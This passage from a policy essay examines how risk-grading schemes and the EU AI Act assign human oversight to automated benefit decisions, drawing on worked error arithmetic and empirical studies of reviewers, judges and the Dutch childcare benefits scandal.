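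In the city's case, this would probably reveal the danger of eviction, and tenants' groups might point out problems that officials had missed, such as landlords who refuse to wait for a late payment. But the supervision would depend on the plan, because HUDERIA does not set a fixed human role for each risk rating.

| Scheme | What sets the grade | City's risk model | Human role that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
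| Ibero-American Charter | List of fields, plus unweighted factors | High risk, very probably | Not fixed; monitoring in general |
| ASEAN Guide | Severity and probability | High severity, debatable probability | In the loop for refusals, on the loop for awards |
| Canada's directive | Percentage score | Level III, or II after the deduction | Human final decision at III; none required at II |
| AI Act | Intended purpose, minus exemptions | High-risk | Effective oversight, not necessarily of each claim |
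| HUDERIA | Gravity, reach, reversibility, probability | Serious risk, probably | Whatever the mitigation plan provides |

The schemes largely agree that the model is dangerous, but they disagree much more about what an official must then do, which is what the household will mainly notice.

### Agencies that grade themselves

Canadian departments fill in their own questionnaires, and under the AI Act the provider decides whether its product is high-risk. Both have a reason to rate the risk low. A few points on the questionnaire could move the city from Level III, where it must pay about fourteen full-time officials to decide every claim, to Level II, where it would only have to check a small sample.

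A department can lower its score without lying, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know an answer. Suppose the supplier keeps its model secret, and the city's score drops from 92 points to 84, or 49.7%, because it can't answer some questions. The city then falls to Level II without any deduction. A department that knows less about its system may therefore have lighter duties. Scoring unknown answers at the maximum would be a simple fix and would give departments a reason to press their suppliers for information.

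Peer review is the main check on the grade. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, projects at Levels II to IV must undergo it, and departments must publish their assessments. An outside expert would therefore review a project that a city wrongly graded Level II, but not one it wrongly graded Level I, where a reviewer would be most likely to find a serious mistake in the grade.

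In the EU, a provider can "self-declare" that a listed system is not high-risk, in the words of the law firm Freshfields. Market surveillance authorities supervise these declarations. The provider wants to sell its product and may know little about the households it will affect. The city knows those households but has no formal say in the classification.

Self-grading is still reasonable because the people running a benefits programme usually understand it better than a central office does, and a government that waited for an outside grade on every small tool would be slow to adopt useful ones. Canada has also revised its criteria and scoring since 2019, according to *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024). Those revisions make it harder to compare the levels that departments reported in different years, but they let the government remove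 bad rules.

### Small harms to many people

Risk levels work best for harms that are obvious in a single case. Suppose an update to the city's model slightly raises the income estimates for 40,000 households, and each loses €12 a month. Together they lose €5.76 million a year. Yet the harm to each household is small and the city can reverse it, so the system could get a low severity rating under ASEAN's matrix and look fairly harmless by CLAD's criteria, which don't include the number of people affected.

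HUDERIA handles scale better because it counts the people affected. Canada's assessment questions cover effects on communities as well as individuals, and its Treasury Board Secretariat suggests reviewing an assessment more often if a system handles high volumes.

A higher grade may not help much, however, if it only puts a person in the loop. An official reading one file is unlikely to notice that €12 is missing, even with 15 minutes to read it. A colleague who compares average awards before and after the update could find the shortfall in an afternoon. Someone has to watch the totals to catch harms spread across many cases, and schemes that treat a person in the loop as the strongest form of supervision can easily leave this out.

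### Systems that only prepare a decision

The British Home Office defended its visa-sorting tool by saying it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". *When is a decision automated?* reports that the department promised in August 2020 to stop using the tool, before a court could hear the case, and that the full details of the algorithm remain unknown. No court ruled on the defence, and other departments can still try it.

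Suppose the city stops refusing claims by score and uses the model only to sort them, which it could truthfully describe as managing workload. It sends the 5,000 highest-scoring claims to a queue that takes three months longer. A household entitled to €340 a month would then be €1,020 behind on its rent before anyone decides its claim, which may well be approved.

The European Commission tries to close this gap in its draft. It would assess a system split into several modules as a whole, including AI agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose. A preparatory function could stay exempt only if it is separable and its outputs do not materially influence the examination of an individual case. The Commission's example of such a case is an application for essential public benefits. If caseworkers in the slow queue can see the score, the model clearly influences how they examine the claim.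 If they can't, the city could argue that the model affects only when they examine it. The ban on exempting profiling would answer that argument better, provided the sorting tool counts as a listed use.

Canada's directive covers triage by machine-defined criteria, so the city would have to grade this system. It might still get a low grade, as the employment insurance workload system did, even though the order in which officials process claims matters a great deal to someone with no income.

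Organisations can also misdescribe their systems by mistake. The law firm Ropes & Gray cites a British regulator's report on recruitment, which found that many employers thought their tools only supported human decisions when in practice the tools were deciding alone. The report covered hiring rather than benefits decisions, but a public manager who has only seen the supplier's presentation could easily make the same mistake.

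### Why not supervise everything equally?

The case for grading supervision by risk is that reviewers are scarce. The EDPS (2026), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, wants oversight to be proportionate to risk, with more formal and robust processes for high-risk uses and lighter ones for other uses.

If the city has 5,000 hours for review a year, the work of about three officials, splitting the time equally gives each of the 100,000 claims three minutes, barely enough to open the file and read the income figure. If the officials concentrate on the 20,000 refusals, they have 15 minutes for each and can ring an employer. The same hours also have to cover whatever else the city automates, and few residents would want an official to spend as long on a parking permit as on a family's rent.

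This is a good argument for grading by risk, but it supports grading individual decisions more than whole systems. At Canada's Level III, an official must make the final decision on every claim the system handles, so officials would spend 20,000 hours on the 80,000 awards. Under ASEAN's matrix, the city could grade refusals and awards separately and spend most of that time elsewhere.

The city couldn't ignore the awards completely, because some of them are wrong too. A review of refusals would miss the household that received €190 instead of €340. A random sample of awards would let the city estimate how often this happens.

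## What a human supervisor must be able to do

A risk level can oblige the city to supervise its benefit model, but the official assigned to do so still needs to know what supervision involves. The Ibero-American Charter calls for human monitoring but doesn't specify the tasks. The AI Act probably has the fullest list of tasks of the regional texts. It divides them between the firm that builds a high-risk system (Article 14) and the public body that uses it (Article 26).

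### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. As reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, it requires the provider to deliver a high-risk system in a form that lets its overseers do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider builds some oversight measures into the software and identifies others for the city to put in place. These measures are meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

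Overseers must understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when it goes wrong. In the city, that includes knowing that the tax register may still list a job that ended last year, noticing that refusals have risen from 400 to 520 a week, and finding out why.

The Act requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This looks like the weakest of the five abilities, because an official can be aware of the bias and still follow the score when tired.

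Supervisors must also be able to interpret the output correctly. A risk score of 0.83 does not necessarily mean an 83% chance of fraud or error. Suppose that officials found a problem in only 30% of past claims with scores between 0.8 and 0.85. The score would then be a reason to open the file, but an official who didn't know this might refuse the claim outright, and about seven in ten such refusals would be wrong.

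The fourth ability is to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. For the household with the outdated income, that means correcting €1,700 to €1,200 before the letter goes out, or changing the award afterwards.

Finally, overseers must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar means, so that it halts "in a safe state". Simply shutting down a benefits system would stop payments that people need for rent, whereas a factory robot is usually safe once it stops moving. For the city, a safe state would probably mean that existing payments continue, the software issues no new refusals, and officials take over new claims. After two weeks, officials would have about 4,000 claims to process, or more than 1,300 hours of work at 20 minutes each, and a supervisor without enough staff for this will be slow to stop the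 system.

### The people the city must assign

According to Austria's communications regulator, RTR, providers are responsible for the basic oversight tools and deployers assign the people. These people must have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as "the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The Act doesn't define support, but time, access to the underlying registers and a colleague to consult all seem to qualify. The city may organise its staff as it likes if it carries out the oversight measures the provider has indicated.

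Article 26 also requires the city to monitor the system in use. If the city has reason to believe the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. This duty gives the stop button some legal backing, because a manager who ignores a supervisor's warning may be breaking the law.

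The city must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. This is short for a benefits office, where a household may not discover that its income was recorded incorrectly until its claim comes up for renewal after a year. By then, the city could have lawfully deleted the record of what the software did. The duty also covers only logs under the city's control, so a city whose supplier hosts the model should secure access to the logs in the contract.

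Regulators will find much of this hard to check. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that Article 14 requires a capability, but outsiders can observe only procedure, such as whether the city appointed and trained a supervisor. Bauer runs a compliance firm and has some interest in the problem being hard, but the point seems right. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the resulting choice between simple checklists, which may miss bad oversight, and empirical tests, which cost far more and must be adapted to each setting.

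### When the duties begin

These requirements do not yet bind the city. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, delayed both articles because technical standards and national supervisory authorities were late. The articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as decisions on benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

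The transition for public authorities' older systems, which runs until 2 August 2030, can also cover newly installed ones. According to the recitals, a supplier needs to have put only one unit of a given type and model on the market before the duties begin, and later units share the transition as long as the design stays the same. The city could therefore install a model in 2029 that its supplier first sold in 2026 and still have until August 2030 to comply.

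The same regulation relaxed a related training duty. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". They now only have to take measures to support it, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 26 still requires training for overseers, so the change matters most for the caseworkers around them, who see the scores every day but have no formal oversight role.

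### Two people for a face match

The Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, typically by comparing their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The requirement to check "separately" affects how many errors the two people catch. Suppose a system produces 1,000 false matches and each checker misses one in ten. About 10 false matches get past both checkers if they work independently, compared with 100 if the second simply agrees with the first. The Act's explanatory notes set a modest standard for separate checks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, one of the two may be the person operating the system, and it can be enough for the system to log their checks automatically.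 It is hard to tell from such a log whether the first checker influenced the second.

The rule also exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law treats a double check as disproportionate. Public bodies are most likely to use such a system in these fields, where a false match could lead to an arrest. There is no two-person rule for benefits, although a wrong refusal can cause a family to lose its home.

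### Four conditions for effective oversight

The legal list does not show whether a person with the five abilities will prevent harm. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and work out what someone needs to avert a risk. An action that would help must be available, and the person must know about the risk and the action, be able to carry the action out, and want to do so.

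| Condition | Meaning | What helps | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can change the system or its effects | Options to stop, override or undo | Too little time to use them |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the situation | Clear outputs, expertise in the field | Automation bias, exhaustion, time pressure |
| Self-control | The person can decide on an action and follow through | Training, a well-designed job | Exhaustion, monotony |
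| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk | Motivation | Conflicting roles |

Options that only seem to make a difference, which the paper calls "pseudo-options", do not give a supervisor causal power. For example, a caseworker might correct an income to €1,200, but the city's software restores €1,700 overnight when it synchronises with the tax register. The household still gets €190 despite the override. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that, in a scenario about a drone crash, overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the outcome than those who had one. This finding is about how people felt, but someone who expects to change nothing has little reason to study the file.

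Article 14 covers the first two conditions fairly well. Understanding and interpreting the system give epistemic access, and overriding and stopping it are forms of causal power. The article addresses self-control mainly through the clause on automation bias, and none of the five abilities concerns intentions. An official who dislikes migrants could have all five and use them to overturn correct awards. Sterz and colleagues give a similar example of a racist overseer in university admissions and count that oversight as ineffective.

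Supervisors' intentions are hard to legislate for, but the city influences them through the way it organises the work. Caseworkers have a reason to approve whatever the system proposes if they have a daily target for closed claims, or if they must write a report after every override but never after an approval. Asking for a short reason in both cases would make the effort more equal. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely, but that design may not stop people who have bad ones.

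Sterz and colleagues also treat causal power, knowledge and self-control as the conditions for moral responsibility. On that account, an official who approves 400 refusals in a morning lacks the knowledge to be responsible for the errors they miss, even though they signed the decisions. Whoever set that pace is a better candidate for blame.

The account is less precise than its formula suggests. An overseer needs "sufficient" causal power and knowledge, but the paper deliberately leaves open how much is enough in a given setting. A city can use the four conditions to identify what its arrangements lack, but not to determine, for example, whether an official needs five minutes or fifty to review a claim.

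### Approving decisions and correcting a process

A supervisor's position in the process also affects what they can do. Baum and Laux describe the role of a human in the loop as constitutive, because no decision is made without that person, and the role of a human on the loop as corrective. They compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch.

If the city requires an official to approve each refusal, no refusals go out on a day when the official is ill. If it instead sends refusals automatically unless the official vetoes them within 24 hours, they all go out. Older scales of automation put these two arrangements on neighbouring steps despite this difference.

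The city can intervene at three points. During the 24-hour window, an official can still stop a wrong decision from reaching the household, because the letter has not gone out. A monthly audit comes too late for that and improves only later decisions, unless the city reopens old ones. The city can also prevent errors by setting limits in advance, such as barring the software from refusing anyone who reports a disability, and revising those limits as it learns. Recital 73 similarly calls, where appropriate, for built-in constraints that the system cannot override.

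Baum and Laux argue that a supervisor who can intervene when needed can protect people better than an official who approves every case. Approving decisions without properly reviewing them may satisfy the literal wording of Article 22 of the GDPR, but it does not satisfy the AI Act's requirement that people can oversee the system effectively. The approving official also works within the process, sees one file at a time and has a queue to clear. A corrective supervisor can choose which files to open, compare this month's refusals with last month's and halt the whole system.

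However, this compares a well-run switch with a badly run gate. An official who spends 20 minutes on a refusal and has the power to change it will do more for that household than a colleague watching a dashboard. Watching is also harder than it sounds. The paper cites a well-known irony of automation, that people who supervise a machine need sustained attention but get less practice at the task itself. The GDPR's limits on automated refusals also apply.

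The city therefore has reason both to review individual claims and to monitor the approval process, and to assign these tasks to different people. Someone who does both is partly checking their own work. Baum and Laux recommend layers of oversight in which caseworkers handle individual decisions, a separate team looks at patterns, and others check compliance with the law. A small town hall may have only one person to do all of this, but the software could at least flag where that official's decisions diverge from an independent benchmark.

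### Screens, records and rehearsals

Official guidance explains how to apply these principles, though often in general terms. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published a non-binding guide to Article 14 that uses an automatic system for granting aid as one of its two examples. AESIA accepts that human intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. The less people can oversee a system, the stricter the other checks on it should be.

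British guidance emphasises testing more. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) analysed 37 British and EU documents on AI in public services. The UK government's AI Playbook calls for validating high-risk decisions and for meaningful human intervention. A separate testing framework recommends testing the override and the triggers that hand a case to a person, and checking whether staff without technical training can spot biased or invented output. It gives an example pass mark in which reviewers find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. A benefits system that only just passed could produce nearly 20,000 unacceptable results a year, so the city should set its own mark much higher.

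An official who sees a high score first on the screen tends to notice whatever fits it. Sterz and colleagues describe two remedies. The system can make officials think about the case for a while before they decide, or it can show its output only after they have formed a view. Users tend to like such systems less. For the household in the example, it would also help to show the stated income of €1,200 next to the register's €1,700, with the date of each figure.

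Records should let someone reconstruct the decision later. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion forum, notes that many organisations can show that someone overrode a system, but far fewer can show what that person saw. The city's log would need to record the score, the model version, the information on the screen and whether the official could have intervened at that moment.

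Staff need a rule for when to escalate a problem, so that doing so does not take courage. The city might decide in advance that if refusals rise by a fifth in a week, the head of the benefits office must decide the same day whether to halt the system. Staff can then rehearse the halt in training, as they would in a fire drill. Training should also include examples of the system's errors, because people who have seen them in training can become better at finding them. AESIA lists "forced error" among its awareness measures. One version would be to mix files with known errors into the ordinary queue and count how many of the errors officials catch.

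### What the city can check for its money

So far the city has allowed 15 minutes to read a claim. Recording the reasons properly adds another five, so each review takes 20 minutes and 100,000 reviews take about 33,300 hours. A full-time official has perhaps 1,600 hours a year for casework after holidays, illness and training, so the city needs 21 officials, compared with about two if each review takes two minutes.

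In two minutes, an official can check that the letter matches the file and that the arithmetic is right. The household with the outdated income passes both checks, because €190 is the correct award for the recorded income of €1,700. With 20 minutes, the official can open the register entry, see that it conflicts with the application, call the applicant or the former employer, and recalculate the award. The shorter review saves staff time but misses the errors that depend on facts outside the system, and catching those errors is the main reason for having a human reviewer.

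A cheaper alternative is to review only a random 2,000 claims a year, but thoroughly. If officials find 20 errors, the true error rate is probably between 0.6% and 1.4%, which is precise enough for the council to judge how well the system works. But a sample of this size leaves most errors uncorrected and is slow to reveal sudden faults. Officials would review about 40 claims a week, so if an update tripled the error rate, they would find an average of 1.2 errors a week instead of 0.4, and would not notice the change for some time.

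If people review only the cases where an AI system is uncertain, as some British guidance describes, their workload can depend heavily on how the system is set up. Yorke tested this by having GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 parliamentary questions into 21 topics under eight reasonable set-ups. The set-ups were almost equally accurate, at 68% to 70%, but a rule that sent every output with a confidence score below 0.99 to a person flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs, depending on the set-up. For the city's 100,000 claims, that would mean between 900 and 41,000 reviews.

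The set-up that flagged 0.9% was also nearly useless as a filter, because the outputs it let through were hardly more accurate than the whole set. This may be partly because that set-up reasoned before answering, and the score may not have measured confidence in the final answer. The experiment involved one model and no real reviewers, but it gives the city a good reason to test its threshold before it cuts staff. A model can also give a wrong answer with high confidence. For 191 questions, all eight set-ups agreed on a topic that differed from the one human coders had chosen, though the humans may sometimes have been mistaken.

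| Plan | Hours a year | Full-time officials | What it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim, 20 minutes | 33,300 | 21 | Most kinds of error in a single file |
| Every claim, 2 minutes | 3,300 | 2 | Clerical slips |
| Random 2,000 claims, 20 minutes | 670 | Less than half of one | The overall error rate |
| Low-confidence claims, 20 minutes | 300 to 13,700 | Less than one to nine | Errors where the model's score is low |

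The city can flag every claim in which two sources disagree, such as an application and a tax record, instead of relying on the model's own confidence. This would catch the €190 award. Suppose that 6,000 awards have such a conflict. Reviewing those, all 20,000 refusals and a random 2,000 of the remaining awards would take about 9,300 hours, which is work for six officials. The city would also need someone to watch the totals who has no claims to review. Six officials are much easier to pay for than 21, but this estimate depends on officials noticing the error when they open a file that contains one.

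## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

An official reviewing the machine's decisions may miss errors and may also change decisions that were correct. Review reduces errors only if officials correct more of them than they introduce.

### When review helps

Suppose the city's system wrongly decides 4% of its 100,000 claims, a higher error rate than assumed so far. Officials review every claim, overriding a share *h* of the wrong outputs and a share *f* of the right ones. Each override either corrects a wrong decision or makes a right one wrong.

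1. The system gets 4,000 claims wrong and 96,000 right.
2. The officials miss 4,000(1 − h) of the wrong ones.
3. They spoil 96,000f of the right ones.
4. The city ends up with 4,000(1 − h) + 96,000f errors.

If the officials catch half of the errors (h = 0.5) and spoil 3% of the right decisions (f = 0.03), the city has 2,000 errors they missed and 2,880 they introduced. The total of 4,880 is 880 more than with no review, so review can add errors even when the reviewers don't sound bad.

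Suppose a system decides 100,000 claims and gets 4,000 wrong. If officials correct a share h of the wrong decisions and spoil a share f of the right ones, review breaks even when 4,000h = 96,000f, or f = h/24. Officials who correct half of the errors can therefore spoil at most about 2.1% of the right decisions before review does more harm than good. For any error rate e, the limit is f = h × e/(1 − e), which falls as the system becomes more accurate. If the system got only 1% of claims wrong, the same officials could spoil no more than about 0.5% of the right decisions.

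Review helps if more than half of the overrides are correct, which an auditor can check by sampling them. In the example, only 2,000 of the 4,880 overrides (41%) are correct.

The same officials catch many more errors if the city chooses which decisions they review. Suppose 3,000 of the 4,000 errors are among the 20,000 refusals.

| Claims reviewed | Wrong before review | Wrong after review | Highest f that still helps (h = 0.5) |
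|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 refusals | 3,000 | 2,010 | 8.8% |
| 80,000 awards | 1,000 | 2,870 | 0.6% |
| All 100,000 | 4,000 | 4,880 | 2.1% |

If officials review only the refusals, the city ends up with 3,010 errors, about a quarter fewer than the system makes alone. The formula counts all errors equally, which makes this arrangement look worse than it is. The officials give 1,500 households the benefit they were owed and wrongly pay 510 others, and most people would accept that trade when the alternative is eviction.

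### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The formula assumes that reviewers are asking the right question. In the Netherlands, officials checked the cases a risk model had flagged, but their checks did not prevent a disaster.

Dutch parents who work or study can get a childcare allowance, which the tax authority pays in advance and settles later. In 2013 the authority began using a risk classification model, trained on past applications it had marked as correct or incorrect. The model gave each new application a score between 0 and 1, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

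According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials received no information about why an application had scored high. They had the file and could demand contracts, invoices and proof of payment from the parents. With no specific suspicion to check, the obvious approach was to go through everything, and a thorough search of a family's childcare paperwork will often turn up a missing signature or an unpaid bill.

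Because the authority read the law as all or nothing, a family that had received €12,000 but could not prove it had paid €300 of its own share might have to repay the full €12,000. The authority also classed many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which shut them out of an ordinary payment plan. Families ended up with debts of tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. Authorities took more than 1,000 children of affected parents into care, though it is unclear how often the debts were the reason. The government has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned a month later.

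Officials could clear a family that the model had wrongly flagged, but they could not change the repayment rule. An official who found a missing €300 and demanded €12,000 was following the authority's policy, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. The government had also expected its extra anti-fraud work to pay for itself, so the office had a reason to recover money and little reason to look for innocent explanations.

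The reviewers also saw only the flagged files. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 families, and 10% of each group have defective paperwork. The model flags 200 families from the first group and 50 from the second. At that rate, perfectly accurate reviewers will find 20 defects in the first group and 5 in the second. Each finding is correct, but the first group is harmed four times as often, and a reviewer couldn't see this disparity by reading any single file.

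In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, noticed part of the problem. She advised that the authority had acted wrongly in one large group of cases and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice.

The model was only one cause. Many people became victims through investigations of whole childminding agencies, in which officials stopped payments to hundreds of families before looking at each case. As in Robodebt, people had chosen the harsh rule, and the model helped determine whom it affected.

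### How often officials disagree

Automation bias, the usual explanation for failures like this, is harder to find in experiments than one might expect. In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands. Participants made decisions about teachers and saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. In the first experiment, the 605 participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert.

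The second experiment, with 904 people, had the same result, but participants were also more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whoever had made the prediction. The researchers call this selective adherence. In the third experiment, they tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found neither pattern. This is encouraging, but they ran the experiment shortly after the childcare scandal. They suspect the scandal had made officials unusually alert to discrimination, and that alertness may not last.

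In at least two real government systems, staff rarely overruled the software. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change a profile, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in only 0.58% of cases. Lack of time and fear of supervisors seem to have been among the reasons. Poland abolished the scheme in 2019 after its constitutional court ruled against it. In Catalonia, prison staff use a system called RisCanvi to rate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with the system 3.2% of the time.

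These rates are hard to interpret on their own. If the system gets 4,000 of 100,000 decisions wrong, the city's officials would override 580 decisions at the Polish rate, so they could correct at most 580 errors and h could not exceed 14.5%. At the Catalan rate they would override 3,200, which could correct anywhere from none to 80% of the errors. A very low override rate therefore limits how many errors review can correct, but we can learn almost nothing from a higher rate until somebody checks whether the overrides were right.

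### Judges and the risk score

American judges disagree with their software far more often than the Polish clerks did. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released. A fixed formula then converts the scores into a recommendation for either release on a signature or cash bail. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a trial in which a judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 cases from the trial.

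| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with its recommendation | 659 of 943 (70%) | 716 of 948 (76%) |
| Was more lenient | 195 (21%) | 162 (17%) |
| Was harsher | 89 (9%) | 70 (7%) |

Seeing the recommendation made the judge's decisions 5.6 percentage points more likely to agree with it. The researchers could not directly observe whether the decisions improved, because when the judge sets cash bail, nobody learns how that person would have behaved after an unconditional release.

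Random assignment gets around part of this problem. Both groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If one group has 30 fewer of these people among those released, the judge must have imposed unnecessary cash bail on about 30 more of them. With this comparison, the researchers found no significant improvement from showing the judge the PSA. They also found that the judge did not reliably override it in the right cases.

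Replacing the judge with the PSA would have been worse, because the PSA recommended cash bail for many more people who did not need it. The judge ignored this mediocre tool about a quarter of the time and did roughly as well with it as without it. The researchers also concluded that the judge should see the PSA only for people with high scores on all three of its risk measures. Even then, the estimated gain was one percentage point fewer wrong decisions. *Triage Score* (2026) extends this work to a second randomised trial, in Utah, where the researchers also have all the information the judges had, including the police affidavits. That should help to show what judges know that the score leaves out.

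Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the wider research on judges and risk scores and find modest effects, frequent overrides and little sign of over-reliance. In Virginia, recommendations based on these scores influenced sentencing less over time. But nearly all of this evidence is American, and judges have a status and independence that benefits clerks lack.

One study in the review covers 62 judges and finds that a minority beat the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release defendants with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts very little. An average across all reviewers hides the best ones, so I think this is one of the more useful findings for the city. It suggests comparing individual reviewers' overrides and asking the best reviewers what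 they look for.

### Overseers with biases of their own

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. About a third decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

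The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or played a game in which they could return borrowed money. The professionals earned more if they chose well. The researchers told them which AI they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not help. Participants followed the fair and generic AIs equally often, and neither very often. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned more by doing what either AI recommended. The generic AI still changed the outcome. People deciding alone had slightly favoured women, but that preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI.

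A biased system can therefore do harm even when overseers trust it little, because small effects in the same direction add up over many decisions. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices as much with AI as without it, so a fair AI did not stop an overseer who preferred German applicants from choosing them. In its summary of the experiment, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

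In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said their role was to represent their employer, and they were reluctant to challenge company guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Dutch officials who reviewed childcare files may have had similar experiences.

Recruiters did better in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), which measured gender fairness as the balance between men and women, with higher scores being fairer. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699, and the candidates recruiters picked from them scored 0.791. The results were fairer still when recruiters looked at the recommendations and then searched by hand. The score doesn't measure whether recruiters chose the best candidates, but the results are a counterexample to the idea that people only add bias.

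Explanations might help overseers, but two experiments produced conflicting results, and neither tested officials doing their own jobs. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which explaining the AI's fairness led non-experts to make fairer parole decisions. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine describes another in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

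### When a person and a machine are worse than one alone

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat that benchmark when the human was the stronger partner and to fall short of it when the AI was. It also fell short in tasks that involved making decisions and beat the benchmark in tasks that involved creating something.

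A plausible reason is that an official has to know when to defer to the system. An official who is better than the system at judging claims is probably also better at noticing when its answer makes no sense. A weaker official will override it at the wrong times, which raises f.

A better model can improve outcomes even when adding an official makes its decisions less accurate. Suppose an official alone gets 80% of claims right. With an old model that gets 75% right, the two together get 84% right. With a new model that gets 95% right, they get 90% right. The second pair is less accurate than its model alone, but households are still better off than with the first pair. So the meta-analysis doesn't support the inference in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. The meta-analysis does imply that the city may be losing accuracy by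 keeping the official in every case, and that the loss is likely to grow as models improve.

The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the AI systems in them are outdated. Newer models will more often outperform people, and people and AI working together did badly when the AI was better than the person.

Most research on officials also concerns risk scores, while offices increasingly use language models, whose drafts need a different kind of checking. Rystrøm and colleagues found that 41% of a sample of widely cited papers on AI in public administration drew broader conclusions than the systems they studied could support. The results on judges likewise may not hold for language models. The Dane County researchers also asked Llama 3, a language model from 2024, to decide the bail cases, and it too was much harsher than the judge. But Llama 3 is an old model and saw only the PSA's inputs,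 so this is weak evidence of what a current model would do with the whole file.

People also find it hard to supervise a system that does a task they know how to do themselves. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants oversaw an AI that graded students' tests. Most started by grading all the tests by hand and comparing their results with the AI's. They thought only later of concentrating on the cases where the AI was likely to fail, such as unusual answers or tests with zero or full marks. Regrading everything is reliable, but it saves no time, and an office that bought the software to save time will not allow it for long.

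### Oversight as an excuse

In 2022, Ben Green, an American scholar of government algorithms, published a survey and critique of 41 policies that call for human oversight.

1. The policies allow agencies to use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
2. They assume that people can do this, but the evidence suggests that people mostly cannot do it as the policies require.
3. An agency can therefore meet the condition without making the algorithm any safer.
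4. It can also point to the overseer if something goes wrong.
5. So the policies make it easier to adopt flawed algorithms, and harder to hold anyone responsible for them.

Wilson and colleagues quote the claim that oversight policies can "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". This implies that a bad oversight rule can be worse than none. A council that might otherwise have rejected a benefits model may agree to buy it once told that an official will check every refusal. EDPS (2025) shares part of this concern and warns that agencies should not use a human's presence to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

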